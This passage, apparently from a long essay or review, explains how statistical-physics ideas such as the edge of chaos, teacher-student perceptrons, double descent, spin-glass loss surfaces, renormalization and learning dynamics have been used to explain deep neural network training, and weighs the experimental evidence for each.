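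ReLU sets the negative half of its inputs to zero, so the mean square of its output is q/2. Without biases, each layer therefore multiplies the variance by σ_w²/2. A weight variance of 2 keeps the signal's variance constant. If the weight variance is 1.5, the signal's variance falls by a quarter in each layer, and after 50 layers it is about 6 parts in 10 million of its original value. If the weight variance is 2.5, the signal's variance grows by a factor of about 70,000 over the same 50 layers.

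Kaiming He and colleagues had derived the critical value of 2 for ReLU networks in 2015 with an elementary variance calculation, without using statistical physics, and it became a common rule for initialising networks. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) generalises it to networks in which random noise multiplies each neuron's output. The critical value is then 2 divided by the mean square of the noise. Physics contributed more when theorists tracked two inputs instead of one.

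### Order, chaos and the depth of trainable networks

A network can preserve the size of its signals and still lose the differences between them. Poole and colleagues derived a second rule for the correlation between two inputs. When the inputs are nearly identical, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²],

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If χ is below 1, the network is in an *ordered* phase, in which all inputs end up looking alike. If χ is above 1, it is in a *chaotic* phase, in which almost identical inputs become very different. The boundary between these phases, where χ = 1, is the *edge of chaos*.

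*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a prediction about training. It showed that the gap between the correlation and its final value shrinks as e^(−l/ξ), where l is the number of layers and ξ is a *depth scale*. In the ordered phase, ξ = −1/ln χ, which is about 19 layers for χ = 0.95 and 99 for χ = 0.99. At the edge of chaos, ξ is infinite.

As gradients pass backwards through the same layers, their mean square also changes by a factor of χ at each one. Over 100 layers, it falls to 0.6% of its original value if χ is 0.95 and grows about 130 times if χ is 1.05. This explains the *vanishing* and *exploding* gradients that had troubled engineers since the 1990s, so it is a retrodiction. The new prediction was that a network can be trained only if its depth is not much greater than ξ, which depends on the architecture and the starting weights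 but not on the data.

Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks with 10 to 300 layers and weight variances from 1 to 4, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two training methods. In each case, training succeeded up to a depth of about 6ξ, and this boundary followed the predicted curve. At that depth, the difference between two inputs has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, to about 0.25% of its initial value. The theory predicted the shape of the boundary, but the number 6 came from the experiment, and Schoenholz and colleagues could not explain it.

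*Dropout*, a form of regularisation that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, allowed a sharper test. Two copies of the same input pass through different sets of active neurons and so become different. According to the theory, this removes the edge of chaos and makes ξ finite for every weight variance, but the size of the gradients can still stay stable. Judging by gradient size alone, very deep networks should therefore train, while ξ implies that they will not. Switching off just 1% of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ accurately predicted the trainable region at all three dropout levels tested.

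In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), Xiao, Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to convolutional networks and found the same boundary between order and chaos. They also showed that starting at this boundary, the edge of chaos, may not be enough, because the condition χ = 1 fixes only the average squared stretch of a small difference. A deep network can still magnify some differences enormously while shrinking others. Random *orthogonal* weights, which preserve the length of every signal, largely avoid this problem. With Gaussian weights at the critical variance, a 4,000-layer network was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after 90,000 training steps, whereas with orthogonal weights of the same variance it reached 95% in 10,000 steps. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) likewise concludes that starting at the edge of chaos is necessary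 for the best trainability but not sufficient.

A further calculation showed that most spatial detail in an image fades with depth, even at the edge of chaos. Xiao and colleagues changed the starting weights to prevent this and trained a 10,000-layer tanh network without residual connections or the other usual aids. It reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. This is one of the most direct demonstrations of a theory borrowed from physics, because the starting weights would have been hard to find by guessing.

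However, test accuracy levelled off after tens or hundreds of layers, and a 50-layer network that processed the images at higher resolution reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks of Schoenholz and colleagues fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly but classified only 55% of test images correctly. Signal propagation explains why some deep networks can be trained and others cannot, but it does not explain generalisation.

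### Narrow networks

The theory is exact only for infinitely wide networks at the start of training. In a network of finite width, each layer's stretch factor varies randomly around its mean, and the effects accumulate over layers. Caesar (2026) gives a simple example in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*. If a squared distance starts at 1 and each layer multiplies it by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, its mean over many networks stays at 1. But a typical network has about as many factors of 1.1 as of 0.9, so over 100 layers its squared distance shrinks to about 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.6. The mean stays at 1 because a few networks have unusually many factors of 1.1.

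The edge of chaos for a typical network therefore lies at a higher weight variance than infinite-width theory predicts. For tanh networks with a bias variance of 0.05, Caesar calculates a shift of about 8/N, where N is the number of neurons per layer. The shift is negligible for 1,000 neurons, but for 64 the formula gives 0.12, and simulations gave 0.14. Over 96 layers of a 64-neuron network, the median squared gradient fell to 8% of its starting value at the uncorrected edge and to 83% at the corrected edge. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the edge moved, because some calculated averages over networks and others simulated individual ones.

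One remaining discrepancy is that the measured shift for orthogonal weights was 13 to 18% below the prediction at moderate widths. Caesar has not found the reason. The theory is still useful because its correction can be calculated and is mostly accurate, so users can tell how wide a network must be before they rely on the simpler version.

### A student that learns from a teacher

Physicists have studied learning mainly in the *teacher-student* setting. A teacher network with random weights labels random inputs, and a student network of the same design is trained to reproduce the labels without access to the teacher's weights. Theorists know exactly how the labels were generated, so they can calculate how closely the student matches the teacher.

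The classic case is the *binary perceptron*, a single neuron whose N weights are all +1 or −1 and whose output is the sign of its weighted sum. The order parameter is the *overlap* R, the fraction of weights on which student and teacher agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a student that agrees on half the weights. The generalisation error depends only on R:

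ε(R) = arccos(R)/π.

A count of the possible students shows what happens as examples accumulate. The number with overlap R is about e^(N S(R)), where S is the entropy per weight. Each example rules out a fraction ε(R) of them, so after αN examples the expected number left is about

exp(N [S(R) + α ln(1 − ε(R))]).

For 1,000 weights, this gives the following rough numbers of surviving students.

| Overlap R | Error on new inputs | 1,000 examples | 1,300 examples | 1,500 examples |
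|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 10⁻⁹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵¹ |
| 0.5 | 33% | 10⁶⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.7 | 25% | 10⁵⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9 | 14% | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

At 1,300 examples, most of the students that still fit every example have an error of about 25% on new inputs, and at 1,500 only the teacher is left. Students that closely resemble the teacher disappear early because there are few of them and each makes a fair number of mistakes. Flipping a single weight out of 1,000 changes the output on about 2% of inputs, so about 26 of the 1,300 examples contradict that student. The error therefore jumps from a substantial value straight to zero. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes a version with very noisy training, in which the student settles where the penalty for errors balances the entropy, and compares the jump to a discontinuous transition in solid-state physics.

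The count puts the jump at 1.448 examples per weight. This is too high, because a few unusual training sets leave enormous numbers of survivors and inflate the average. Physicists wanted the typical number instead, which requires averaging its logarithm. They used the *replica method*, a technique from the theory of spin glasses that considers several copies of the system at once. Haussler and colleagues note that it relies on swapping the order of two limits without a rigorous justification. Géza Györgyi used it in 1990 to predict the transition, at about 1.245 examples per weight. In the same year, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, also found a discontinuous transition for discrete weights, and they published a fuller treatment in 1992. (This was the same Tishby who later proposed the information bottleneck.)

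Mathematicians and computer scientists then checked the claim independently. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved that with 2.0821 examples per weight the teacher is almost certainly the only solution left. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, lowered this to 1.448, the same figure as the simple count. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) put the transition at about 1.249, which agrees with what physicists had calculated 27 years earlier using an unproven method.

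However, the transition occurs in a very special learner, one with binary weights. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that when the weights are continuous, as they are in deep networks, and the training error is smooth, the generalisation error falls gradually, in inverse proportion to the number of examples. The binary transition also concerns which solutions exist, and a training algorithm may not find them. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes that the teacher is isolated from other solutions, so a search that improves the student in small steps has no indication that it is close. It is not known whether any efficient algorithm can find the teacher just above the threshold.

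### Exact solutions for larger networks

For decades, exact teacher-student solutions required networks that were very narrow, linear or effectively kernel machines. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) used the replica method in *Statistical physics of deep learning* to solve a much harder case, in which the layers are nonlinear, their width is proportional to the number of inputs, and the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights. They argue that language models are in a similar regime, because developers increase model size and training text in roughly equal proportion.

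The solution has two phases. With little data, the best possible student learns combinations of the teacher's features without separating them. If it has one hidden layer, it behaves like the best quadratic approximation to the teacher. Above a critical amount of data, the student's hidden neurons begin to match individual neurons in the teacher, which Barbier and colleagues call *specialisation*. Neurons with more influence on the output specialise first, and layers near the input specialise before deeper ones. Unlike the fixed tangent kernel, this theory accounts for representation learning, and it explains how a trained network beats a model with fixed random features and about three times as many parameters.

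Barbier and colleagues tested these results on networks with one and two hidden layers. A sampling method that started close to the teacher's weights reached the predicted best error. But when the teacher's output weights took only discrete values, practical algorithms, including Adam, got stuck in the worse, unspecialised solutions that the theory also describes. For many teachers, the time needed to find the better solution seems to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

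The results also assume that the student is given the teacher's architecture and the distribution of its weights. With three or more hidden layers, the formulas cover only specially modified activation functions, such as tanh with its linear part removed, because the number of order parameters otherwise becomes unmanageable. The formulas describe the outcome of ideal learning but don't describe the path of gradient descent.

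### Double descent, thirty years early

Statistics textbooks long taught that test error falls and then rises as a model grows, because a large model fits the noise in its data. Double descent, with its second fall in test error, contradicts this. The basic effect appears in linear regression. Suppose a model has d weights and sees n examples with random Gaussian inputs, and that training finds the smallest weights that fit, as gradient descent from zero does. If the correct function has an average square of 1 and the labels contain noise of variance s², the average squared error relative to the correct function is

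(1 − n/d) + s² n/(d − n − 1) when n is less than d − 1, and

s² d/(n − d − 1) when n is greater than d + 1.

The first term is the part of the function that the examples have not covered, and the others come from noise. For 100 weights and a noise variance of 0.25:

| Examples | 0 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.00 | 0.76 | 2.60 | 2.78 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Near 100 examples, there is just enough data to determine the weights. The examples barely cover some directions in the input space, so the model needs huge weights along them to fit the noise. With far fewer examples, many solutions fit the data, and the one with the smallest weights avoids this problem. With far more examples, the noise averages out.

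Around 1990, physicists including Manfred Opper and colleagues calculated learning curves with this peak. Others calculated that training a linear network slows near the same point, taking time proportional to 1/(1 − √α)², where α is the number of examples per weight. At α = 0.9, training takes about 95 times as long as at α = 0.25. This slowing helps explain why practitioners rarely saw the peak, since those who stop training early never reach the huge weights that cause it. Penalties on large weights also flatten the peak.

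The calculations had little effect outside physics. They appeared mostly in physics journals, concerned single-layer networks, and plotted error against the amount of data, whereas statisticians were arguing about the size of models. Zdeborová (2020) recounts in *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* that in 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman still listed as an open problem why networks with so many parameters do not overfit. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues rediscovered the pattern in work published in 2019. They plotted error against model size, found the second descent in neural networks and several other kinds of model, and gave the pattern its name. Marco Loog and colleagues pointed out the earlier papers the following year.

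A prediction that nobody read can still count as evidence, because the theorists fixed their answer before the later experiments and could not have adjusted it to fit. The prediction was also specific, with a peak at one example per weight for a linear model. But someone searching decades of old calculations will usually find one that resembles a new discovery, so the physicists should get credit only for what they calculated. They had not shown that deep networks would behave like linear ones. The formula above is also a simple alternative to their calculation, because it follows from standard results about random matrices without any statistical physics. And because nobody read the prediction, it did not change what engineers expected or give them anything to use.

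### Random teachers and real data

A common objection to this tradition is that real images and sentences are nothing like Gaussian noise, and that real tasks do not come from networks with random weights. Zdeborová concedes much of this, and does not consider the early work a theory of deep learning because it used unstructured data and networks with at most two layers, and did not solve the behaviour of gradient-based training. The reply is that physicists routinely learn from models that omit most of reality. The Ising model leaves out quantum mechanics and the details of particular materials, yet it explains how a magnet loses its magnetisation when heated.

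The comparison is a fair defence of simple models, but physicists trust the Ising model because measurements on real magnets agree with it. Simplified models of learning need the same kind of support, and some results have more of it than others. The objection hardly affects signal propagation, because its order parameters describe the network before training and its predictions held for real images. Canatar and colleagues' formula for kernel regression, which also came from statistical physics, is a good example of how to answer the objection, because it takes the structure of real data as an input.

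The binary perceptron has no comparable support, and its sudden transition depends on assumptions that practical networks do not meet. Support for the theory of Barbier and colleagues falls between these two cases. They extended it to correlated inputs and confirmed it in tests that included MNIST images, but it still needs a teacher network to define the task. They defend that choice by arguing that large networks can approximate almost any function. This shows that a suitable teacher exists for most tasks, but not that its weights would look random. That matters because the formulas depend on the distribution of those weights once the student begins to specialise.

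## How far did the spin-glass and renormalization analogies get?

Signal propagation theory succeeded because researchers can measure its order parameters in an untrained network. Two other analogies from statistical physics were more ambitious. One treats a network's loss as the energy of a spin glass to explain why training succeeds. The other treats each layer as a step of *renormalization*, a method for describing a physical system at larger and larger scales, to explain what the layers learn. Both analogies included an explicit mathematical mapping, so critics could see exactly what each one assumed.

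### From a network to a spin glass

The spin glasses behind Hopfield's memory network have random couplings and a rugged energy landscape with many valleys. The *spherical* spin glass is a version that is easier to analyse. Its spins w₁, w₂, …, w_Λ are real numbers instead of ±1, and their squares must average 1. If the spins interact three at a time, the energy is

E = (1/Λ) Σ Xᵢⱼₖ wᵢ wⱼ wₖ,

where Λ is the number of spins, the sum runs over all triples, and the couplings Xᵢⱼₖ are independent Gaussian random numbers.

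The output of a ReLU network has a similar form. Each neuron either passes on its total input or outputs zero, so the network's output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input value multiplied by every weight along the way, or nothing if any neuron on the path outputs zero. With three layers of weights, each term contains a product of three weights.

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, turned this resemblance into an equality with five main assumptions.

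| Assumption | Real networks |
|---|---|
| Each path has its own independent Gaussian input | All paths from the same input share its value |
| Every path is equally likely to be active, whatever the input | The input and the weights determine which paths are active |
| A small set of distinct weights could replace the full set with little loss of accuracy | Earlier experiments had found up to 95% of weights redundant |
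| These distinct weights appear about equally often on the paths | Nothing in training ensures this |
| The average squared weight is fixed | Ordinary training lets it change |

The assumptions about redundancy and equal use remove most of the network. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons and a single output has 7,550 weights and 250,000 paths. The mapping sets the number of spins to the cube root of the number of paths, which is about 63. Even if 95% of the weights were redundant, about 380 would remain.

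Choromanska and colleagues called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic". According to *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016), they later singled out the assumptions of independent inputs and independent paths as unrealistic, and posed removing such assumptions as an open problem. Kawaguchi also noticed that the labels do not appear in the final formula, so the loss is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. Like the standard generalisation bounds, it does not depend on whether the labels are true or random.

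### Why most minima should be good

A *critical point* is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. Its *index* is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves downwards. A local minimum has index 0. A saddle point usually has a higher index, so gradient descent can escape along one of these directions.

Mathematicians had already shown that in a large spherical spin glass, all the local minima and all the saddle points with a small index lie in a narrow band of energies just above the lowest possible one. The bottom layer of this band contains only minima, the next also contains saddle points of index 1, the one above that adds index 2, and so on. Above the band, almost every critical point is a saddle with many downward directions.

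For three-way interactions, the formulas give a lowest energy of about −1.657 per spin and put the top of the band at −1.633, so almost every local minimum is within about 1.5% of the lowest possible energy. If a network's loss had this shape, gradient descent would rarely end in a bad minimum. The theory also implied that the global minimum becomes harder to reach as networks grow. Choromanska and colleagues argued that this is harmless because the global minimum often overfits.

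"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" tested the spin-glass analogy by training networks with 25 to 500 hidden neurons on shrunken images of handwritten digits, from 1,000 random starts. The final test losses varied less in larger networks, just as the final energies varied less in simulated spin glasses with more spins. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 neurons to 0.41 with 500, so finding a slightly lower minimum mattered less in large networks.

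The agreement is weaker than it looks. These networks had one hidden layer, or two layers of weights, so the corresponding spin-glass energy contains only products of two spins. On a sphere, such an energy has a single pair of opposite, equally deep minima rather than a band of many different ones. The experiment therefore could not test the predicted layers of minima, and the mapping does not explain the wide range of final losses in the small networks.

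### The same conclusion without spin glasses

Kawaguchi reached a stronger conclusion by a different method, proving that every local minimum of a deep linear network with the squared loss is a global minimum, whatever the depth and the widths. The proof assumes only mild conditions on the data.

Training can still be hard, because linear networks with two or more hidden layers also have saddle points with no downward curvature. For example, a network that multiplies its input by three weights in a row, and has to learn to reproduce the input, can have the loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)². When all three weights are zero, the gradient and all second derivatives are zero, so neither slope nor curvature can be used to find a direction that lowers the loss.

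For ReLU networks, Kawaguchi discarded five of the seven assumptions the earlier group had listed and weakened the other two. The proof still assumes that every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over this random activity turns the network into a linear one, to which the theorem applies. This gives a simple alternative to the spin-glass account, with fewer assumptions and a stronger conclusion. But the averaging also removes the nonlinearity, and without nonlinearity a deep network can compute only what a linear model can.

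Some researchers extended the original mapping. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) applied it to networks with residual connections. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) removed the restriction to ReLU and reported both strengths and weaknesses. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer tries to derive an explicit link and instead uses spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

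### Does training behave like a glass?

A system's movement is also evidence about its landscape, and researchers can measure it without the mapping's assumptions. A suddenly cooled glass *ages*, meaning the longer it has been cold, the longer it takes to move away from its current state. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) looked for ageing in four networks, from one with a single hidden layer to an 18-layer residual network. They recorded how far the weights moved after different waiting times and compared the results with a spherical spin glass with three-way interactions.

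The networks aged, meaning that their dynamics slowed over time, while their loss was falling. In both the networks and the spin glass, the slowdown seemed to come from a growing number of nearly flat directions rather than from barriers they had to cross. But ageing is poor evidence for a rugged landscape, because it also appeared in a very wide network with one hidden layer, which closely resembles a model that provably has no bad local minima.

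Late in training, the networks behaved differently from the spin glass, which stays trapped above its lowest energy and keeps ageing. In most of the networks, the loss came close to zero, ageing stopped, and the weights wandered around the bottom of the landscape. The residual network did not train for long enough to show this phase clearly. The other networks' behaviour contradicts the prediction that large networks have more trouble reaching the global minimum, which the random-label experiment had already cast doubt on.

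When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut the network's single hidden layer from 10,000 neurons to 10, it did behave like a glass. Its loss on CIFAR-10 levelled off above zero, and its weights moved as if stuck in a poor minimum. The researchers conjectured that a phase transition separates networks with too few weights from networks with more than enough. The result supports Choromanska and colleagues' claim that small networks are prone to bad minima, although it comes from a single small network. On this evidence, the spin glass describes networks too small for their task better than it describes the large ones engineers use.

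### Coarse-graining and the flow of couplings

Renormalization starts with *coarse-graining*, which replaces a group of neighbouring parts with a single part that summarises them. In a magnet, for example, one spin might stand for the average of a 2 × 2 block. The new spins form a smaller system with new couplings. Repeating the step changes the couplings again, and the path they follow is called the *flow*. Interactions that grow along the flow are called *relevant* because they determine large-scale behaviour, and those that shrink are called *irrelevant*. Very different materials can behave alike near a phase transition because their couplings flow towards the same values.

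Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, illustrate this with a one-dimensional chain of Ising spins. Suppose neighbouring spins have a coupling J, in units of the temperature. Summing over both states of every second spin leaves a chain with a new coupling J′, where

tanh J′ = (tanh J)².

If J starts at 1, four steps reduce it to 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. Distant spins are therefore almost independent, which is why a one-dimensional chain does not become a magnet at any temperature above zero.

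### An exact mapping

Mehta and Schwab connected this procedure to *restricted Boltzmann machines*, an early building block of deep learning. Such a machine has visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h. Each joint state has an energy E(v, h) and a probability proportional to e^(−E). Training adjusts the weights in E until the probabilities of the visible states match the data as closely as possible. In a deep stack, the hidden units of one machine provide the data for the next.

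In a version of renormalization due to the physicist Leo Kadanoff, a function T(v, h) connects the original spins v to the coarse-grained spins h. If H(v) is the energy of the original spins, the mapping is

T(v, h) = −E(v, h) + H(v).

With this choice, the machine's hidden units have exactly the same energy function as the coarse-grained spins. But this follows by substitution for any weights, trained or untrained, so the equation alone implies nothing about what a machine will learn. Kadanoff's procedure is exact if e^T, summed over all hidden states, equals 1 for every visible state. For the machine, this means reproducing the data distribution perfectly.

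Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples from a two-dimensional Ising model near its critical temperature. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact patch of the original spins, and the patches grew from layer to layer, as they do in block renormalization. The network's design did not specify which spins were neighbours.

This finding may have a simpler explanation. Mehta and Schwab trained with a penalty that favoured sparse connections, and made it strong enough to stop hidden units from connecting to everything. Since nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, any method that summarises the data with few connections might find similar patches. The paper still attracted a lot of attention, and the 2020 review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* describes it as "very influential".

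### The cat and the dog

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected to the logic of the mapping. Physicists often judge coarse-graining by whether it preserves the free energy, from which they derive large-scale properties such as magnetisation. Lin and colleagues constructed an example that preserves the free energy but gives the visible units the wrong probabilities, which shows that a procedure can succeed as renormalization and still fail to learn the data.

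Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied to a draft of this argument in *Comment on “Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”*. They pointed out that the example violates their condition on T, which is stricter than preserving the free energy because it must hold for each visible state separately. They also admitted that an equation in their original paper had wrongly presented the two conditions as equivalent, an error they called a typo.

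The reply made the algebra work under a stricter condition, but Lin and colleagues answered that even this condition does not amount to renormalization. It holds, for example, when a machine's visible units reproduce the data perfectly and its hidden units are just coin tosses that summarise nothing. By that standard, they wrote, a cat in a thermal bath would be a renormalized dog, as long as the cat and the dog do not interact.

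Lin and colleagues' broader objection was that renormalization requires someone to decide in advance which features matter. Physicists do this when they choose to predict magnetisation or heat capacity. A Boltzmann machine receives only raw data, with nothing to distinguish features from noise. Lin and colleagues therefore compared renormalization to supervised learning, where labels provide that information.

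### Numerical tests

de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, made the same logical point with an example of their own and then looked for something to measure. If a machine coarse-grains as renormalization does, each hidden unit should correlate with a compact patch of visible units. They trained machines on 30,000 Ising configurations near the critical temperature and compared these correlations with the ones that block averaging produces. The patterns were similar and faded with distance at about the same rate, although the machine's values had an offset that the researchers could not explain. On a larger lattice, some hidden units seemed to respond to several separate patches.

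They also studied what happens when a trained machine's output repeatedly becomes its next input. Physicists know the *scaling dimensions* of the Ising model at its critical temperature, numbers that determine how fast correlations fall with distance. The machine's patterns were consistent with the correct value of 1/8 for the spins, which reveal large-scale structure. For a quantity that depends on smaller-scale structure, the correct value is 1, but the machine's estimates never settled. Their error bars were larger than the range of the plot, so this result failed to confirm the analogy but did not precisely measure a difference.

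*Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow* (Iso, Shiba and Yokoo, 2018) reports a clearer difference. The researchers trained a machine on Ising configurations at temperatures from 0 to 6, and the temperature of the patterns it generated moved towards the critical value of 2.27. Renormalization moves the temperature away from that value, because each step makes an ordered system look more ordered and a disordered one more disordered.

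The direction of the flow is essential to the source, so by Hesse's standard the analogy fails for repeated passes through one machine. Mehta and Schwab's proposal was about successive layers of a stack, so this result doesn't refute it, but the proposal has less support than the word "exact" in their title suggests.

### Flows that researchers can calculate

Renormalization has been more useful when theorists apply it to quantities they can calculate in a specific model. In the 2022 textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin follow the probability distribution of an untrained network's activity from layer to layer. At infinite width, their calculation reduces to the variance rule of signal propagation theory. At finite width, the distribution deviates from a Gaussian, and the deviation grows with depth.

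A deep linear network shows why. Suppose each layer has n neurons and the random weights have variance 1/n. Each layer then multiplies the mean square of the activity by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. If the mean square starts at 1, its variance after L layers is

(1 + 2/n)^L − 1,

which is about 2L/n for networks much wider than they are deep. With 10 layers of 100 neurons, the variance is 0.22, and with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons it is again 0.22. With 10 layers of 1,000 neurons it is only 0.02. The ratio of depth to width therefore determines how close such a network is to its infinite-width limit. Anyone can check this by drawing random weights. The linear case needs only elementary probability, so the language of renormalization is optional there.

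*Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, a 2024 paper by Jessica Howard, Zohar Ringel and colleagues, coarse-grains a kernel instead of a network. It removes the modes that cannot be learned from the available data and calculates their effect on the remaining ones. If a kernel has 1,000 such modes, each with eigenvalue 0.001, together they add about 1 to the similarity of each input with itself, but typically only about 0.03 to the similarity of two different inputs. Deleting these modes and adding 1 to the diagonal of the similarity table therefore gives nearly the same predictions as keeping them. A ridge penalty also adds a constant to the diagonal, so the unlearnable modes act like extra regularisation.

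Other recent work applies renormalization to deep networks themselves. *Dynamic neuron approach to deep neural networks* (2024) decouples the neurons to make the analysis possible, and *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) addresses universality and scaling laws.

Some AI safety researchers hope to interpret trained networks using these methods and, more generally, quantum field theory, the branch of physics in which renormalization first developed. A very wide network with random weights behaves like a field without interactions, and finite width adds weak interactions that physicists know how to approximate. They start from the idea that any explanation of a network holds only at a certain level of detail. A very coarse explanation may miss dangerous behaviour, and a very fine one is too complicated to use. Renormalization could offer a systematic way to decide which details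 are safe to ignore. Supporters acknowledge that physicists tend to overvalue simple models, and that their methods may work only in isolated cases when the data are as messy as web text.

Physics has succeeded with systems that have many scales, which is a good reason to try a field theory of trained networks but not evidence that any particular calculation will work. Signal propagation theory and the spin-glass loss surface both came from statistical physics, but their assumptions differ in how well they match real networks. Signal propagation theory assumes random starting weights, which engineers do use. The spin-glass mapping assumes a separate input for every path, which no network has. A field theory of trained networks would have to state its assumptions just as explicitly. It could then predict, for example, which internal details of a network researchers can remove without changing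 its behaviour.

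## Does treating training as a dynamical system predict how it unfolds?

Unlike the spin-glass and renormalization analogies, dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time, doesn't require mapping a network onto a physical system, because gradient descent is already a dynamical system. Such a system has a *state*, which contains everything that determines what happens next, and a rule for updating it. In training, the state is the list of weights and the rule is the gradient descent update. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers know this rule exactly, whereas for most complex systems they have to infer the rule from observations.

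A *fixed point* is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. For gradient descent, this is any point where the gradient is zero. A fixed point is *stable* if the system returns to it after a small push, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, and *unstable* if a small push sends the system further away, like a pencil balanced on its tip. A *flow* is a system that moves continuously instead of in steps. As the learning rate shrinks towards zero, gradient descent approaches the *gradient flow*, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

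Calling training a dynamical system predicts nothing by itself. Millions of weights interact, so the exact rule for how they change is too complicated to reason about. Theorists therefore look for a simpler system that follows the same course, and they can test each candidate by running it alongside real training.

### Learning one pattern at a time

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training dynamics of a *deep linear network* with one hidden layer. Such a network has no nonlinear functions, but its training is still nonlinear because its output depends on products of weights.

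They split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two are correlated in the training data. The network represents a mode through a first-layer weight a and a second-layer weight b, whose product u = ab should end up equal to s. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both grow slowly while they are small. If a and b start equal, then

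τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The fixed point at u = 0 is unstable and the one at u = s is stable. Starting from u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)).

If u₀ is 0.001, a mode of strength 4 reaches half its strength after about 1.04τ, and a mode of strength 1 after about 3.45τ. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned at different times. For comparison, the last column gives the result for a single layer that starts from zero.

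| Time, in units of τ | Strength 4 | Strength 1 | Single layer, any strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1 | 43% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The single layer learns every mode at the same rate and starts improving immediately. With two layers, each mode has a long plateau followed by a fast rise, and the network finishes learning the strong mode before the weak one has risen much. Two-layer training also differs from training with a fixed tangent kernel, where the speed of learning depends on the inputs and the architecture but not the labels. In the two-layer network, the strength s depends on the labels, so the network first learns the patterns that matter most for the task.

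The solution assumes a very small learning rate, inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, and starting weights aligned with the modes. Saxe and colleagues tested it on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the solution closely, even though those weights were not aligned with the modes. A tanh network followed it reasonably well, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depended on the task.

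Plateaus were already familiar from simulations, so the analysis explained them after the fact. The formula also gave testable predictions of the order in which modes appear and how long each one takes. The same analysis led to random orthogonal starting weights, which keep learning time in linear networks from growing with depth. Xiao and colleagues later used orthogonal weights to train very deep nonlinear networks.

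Some nonlinear networks also learn in steps. Simon and colleagues report that they often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, and that wide networks in rich training often learn parts of a task one after another if their starting weights are very small. In the formula, smaller starting weights lengthen the delay between steps. Reducing u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 roughly doubles the delay between the two modes in the example, from 2.4τ to 5.0τ. *Neural networks* (2023) describes an application to child development, in which deep linear networks reproduced several effects that psychologists had modelled with nonlinear networks, including that children learn broad categories before narrow ones.

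### The edge of stability

The gradient flow ignores the size of the steps, which can decide whether training works at all. Consider a loss of ½ax², a parabola with curvature a. Its gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηa) xₜ.

If a is between 0 and 2/η, the factor 1 − ηa is between −1 and 1, and x converges to the minimum. If a is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a curvature a of 20 and a learning rate η of 0.09, the factor is −0.8, and after 20 steps x is about 1% of its initial size. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and after 20 steps x is about 38 times its initial size.

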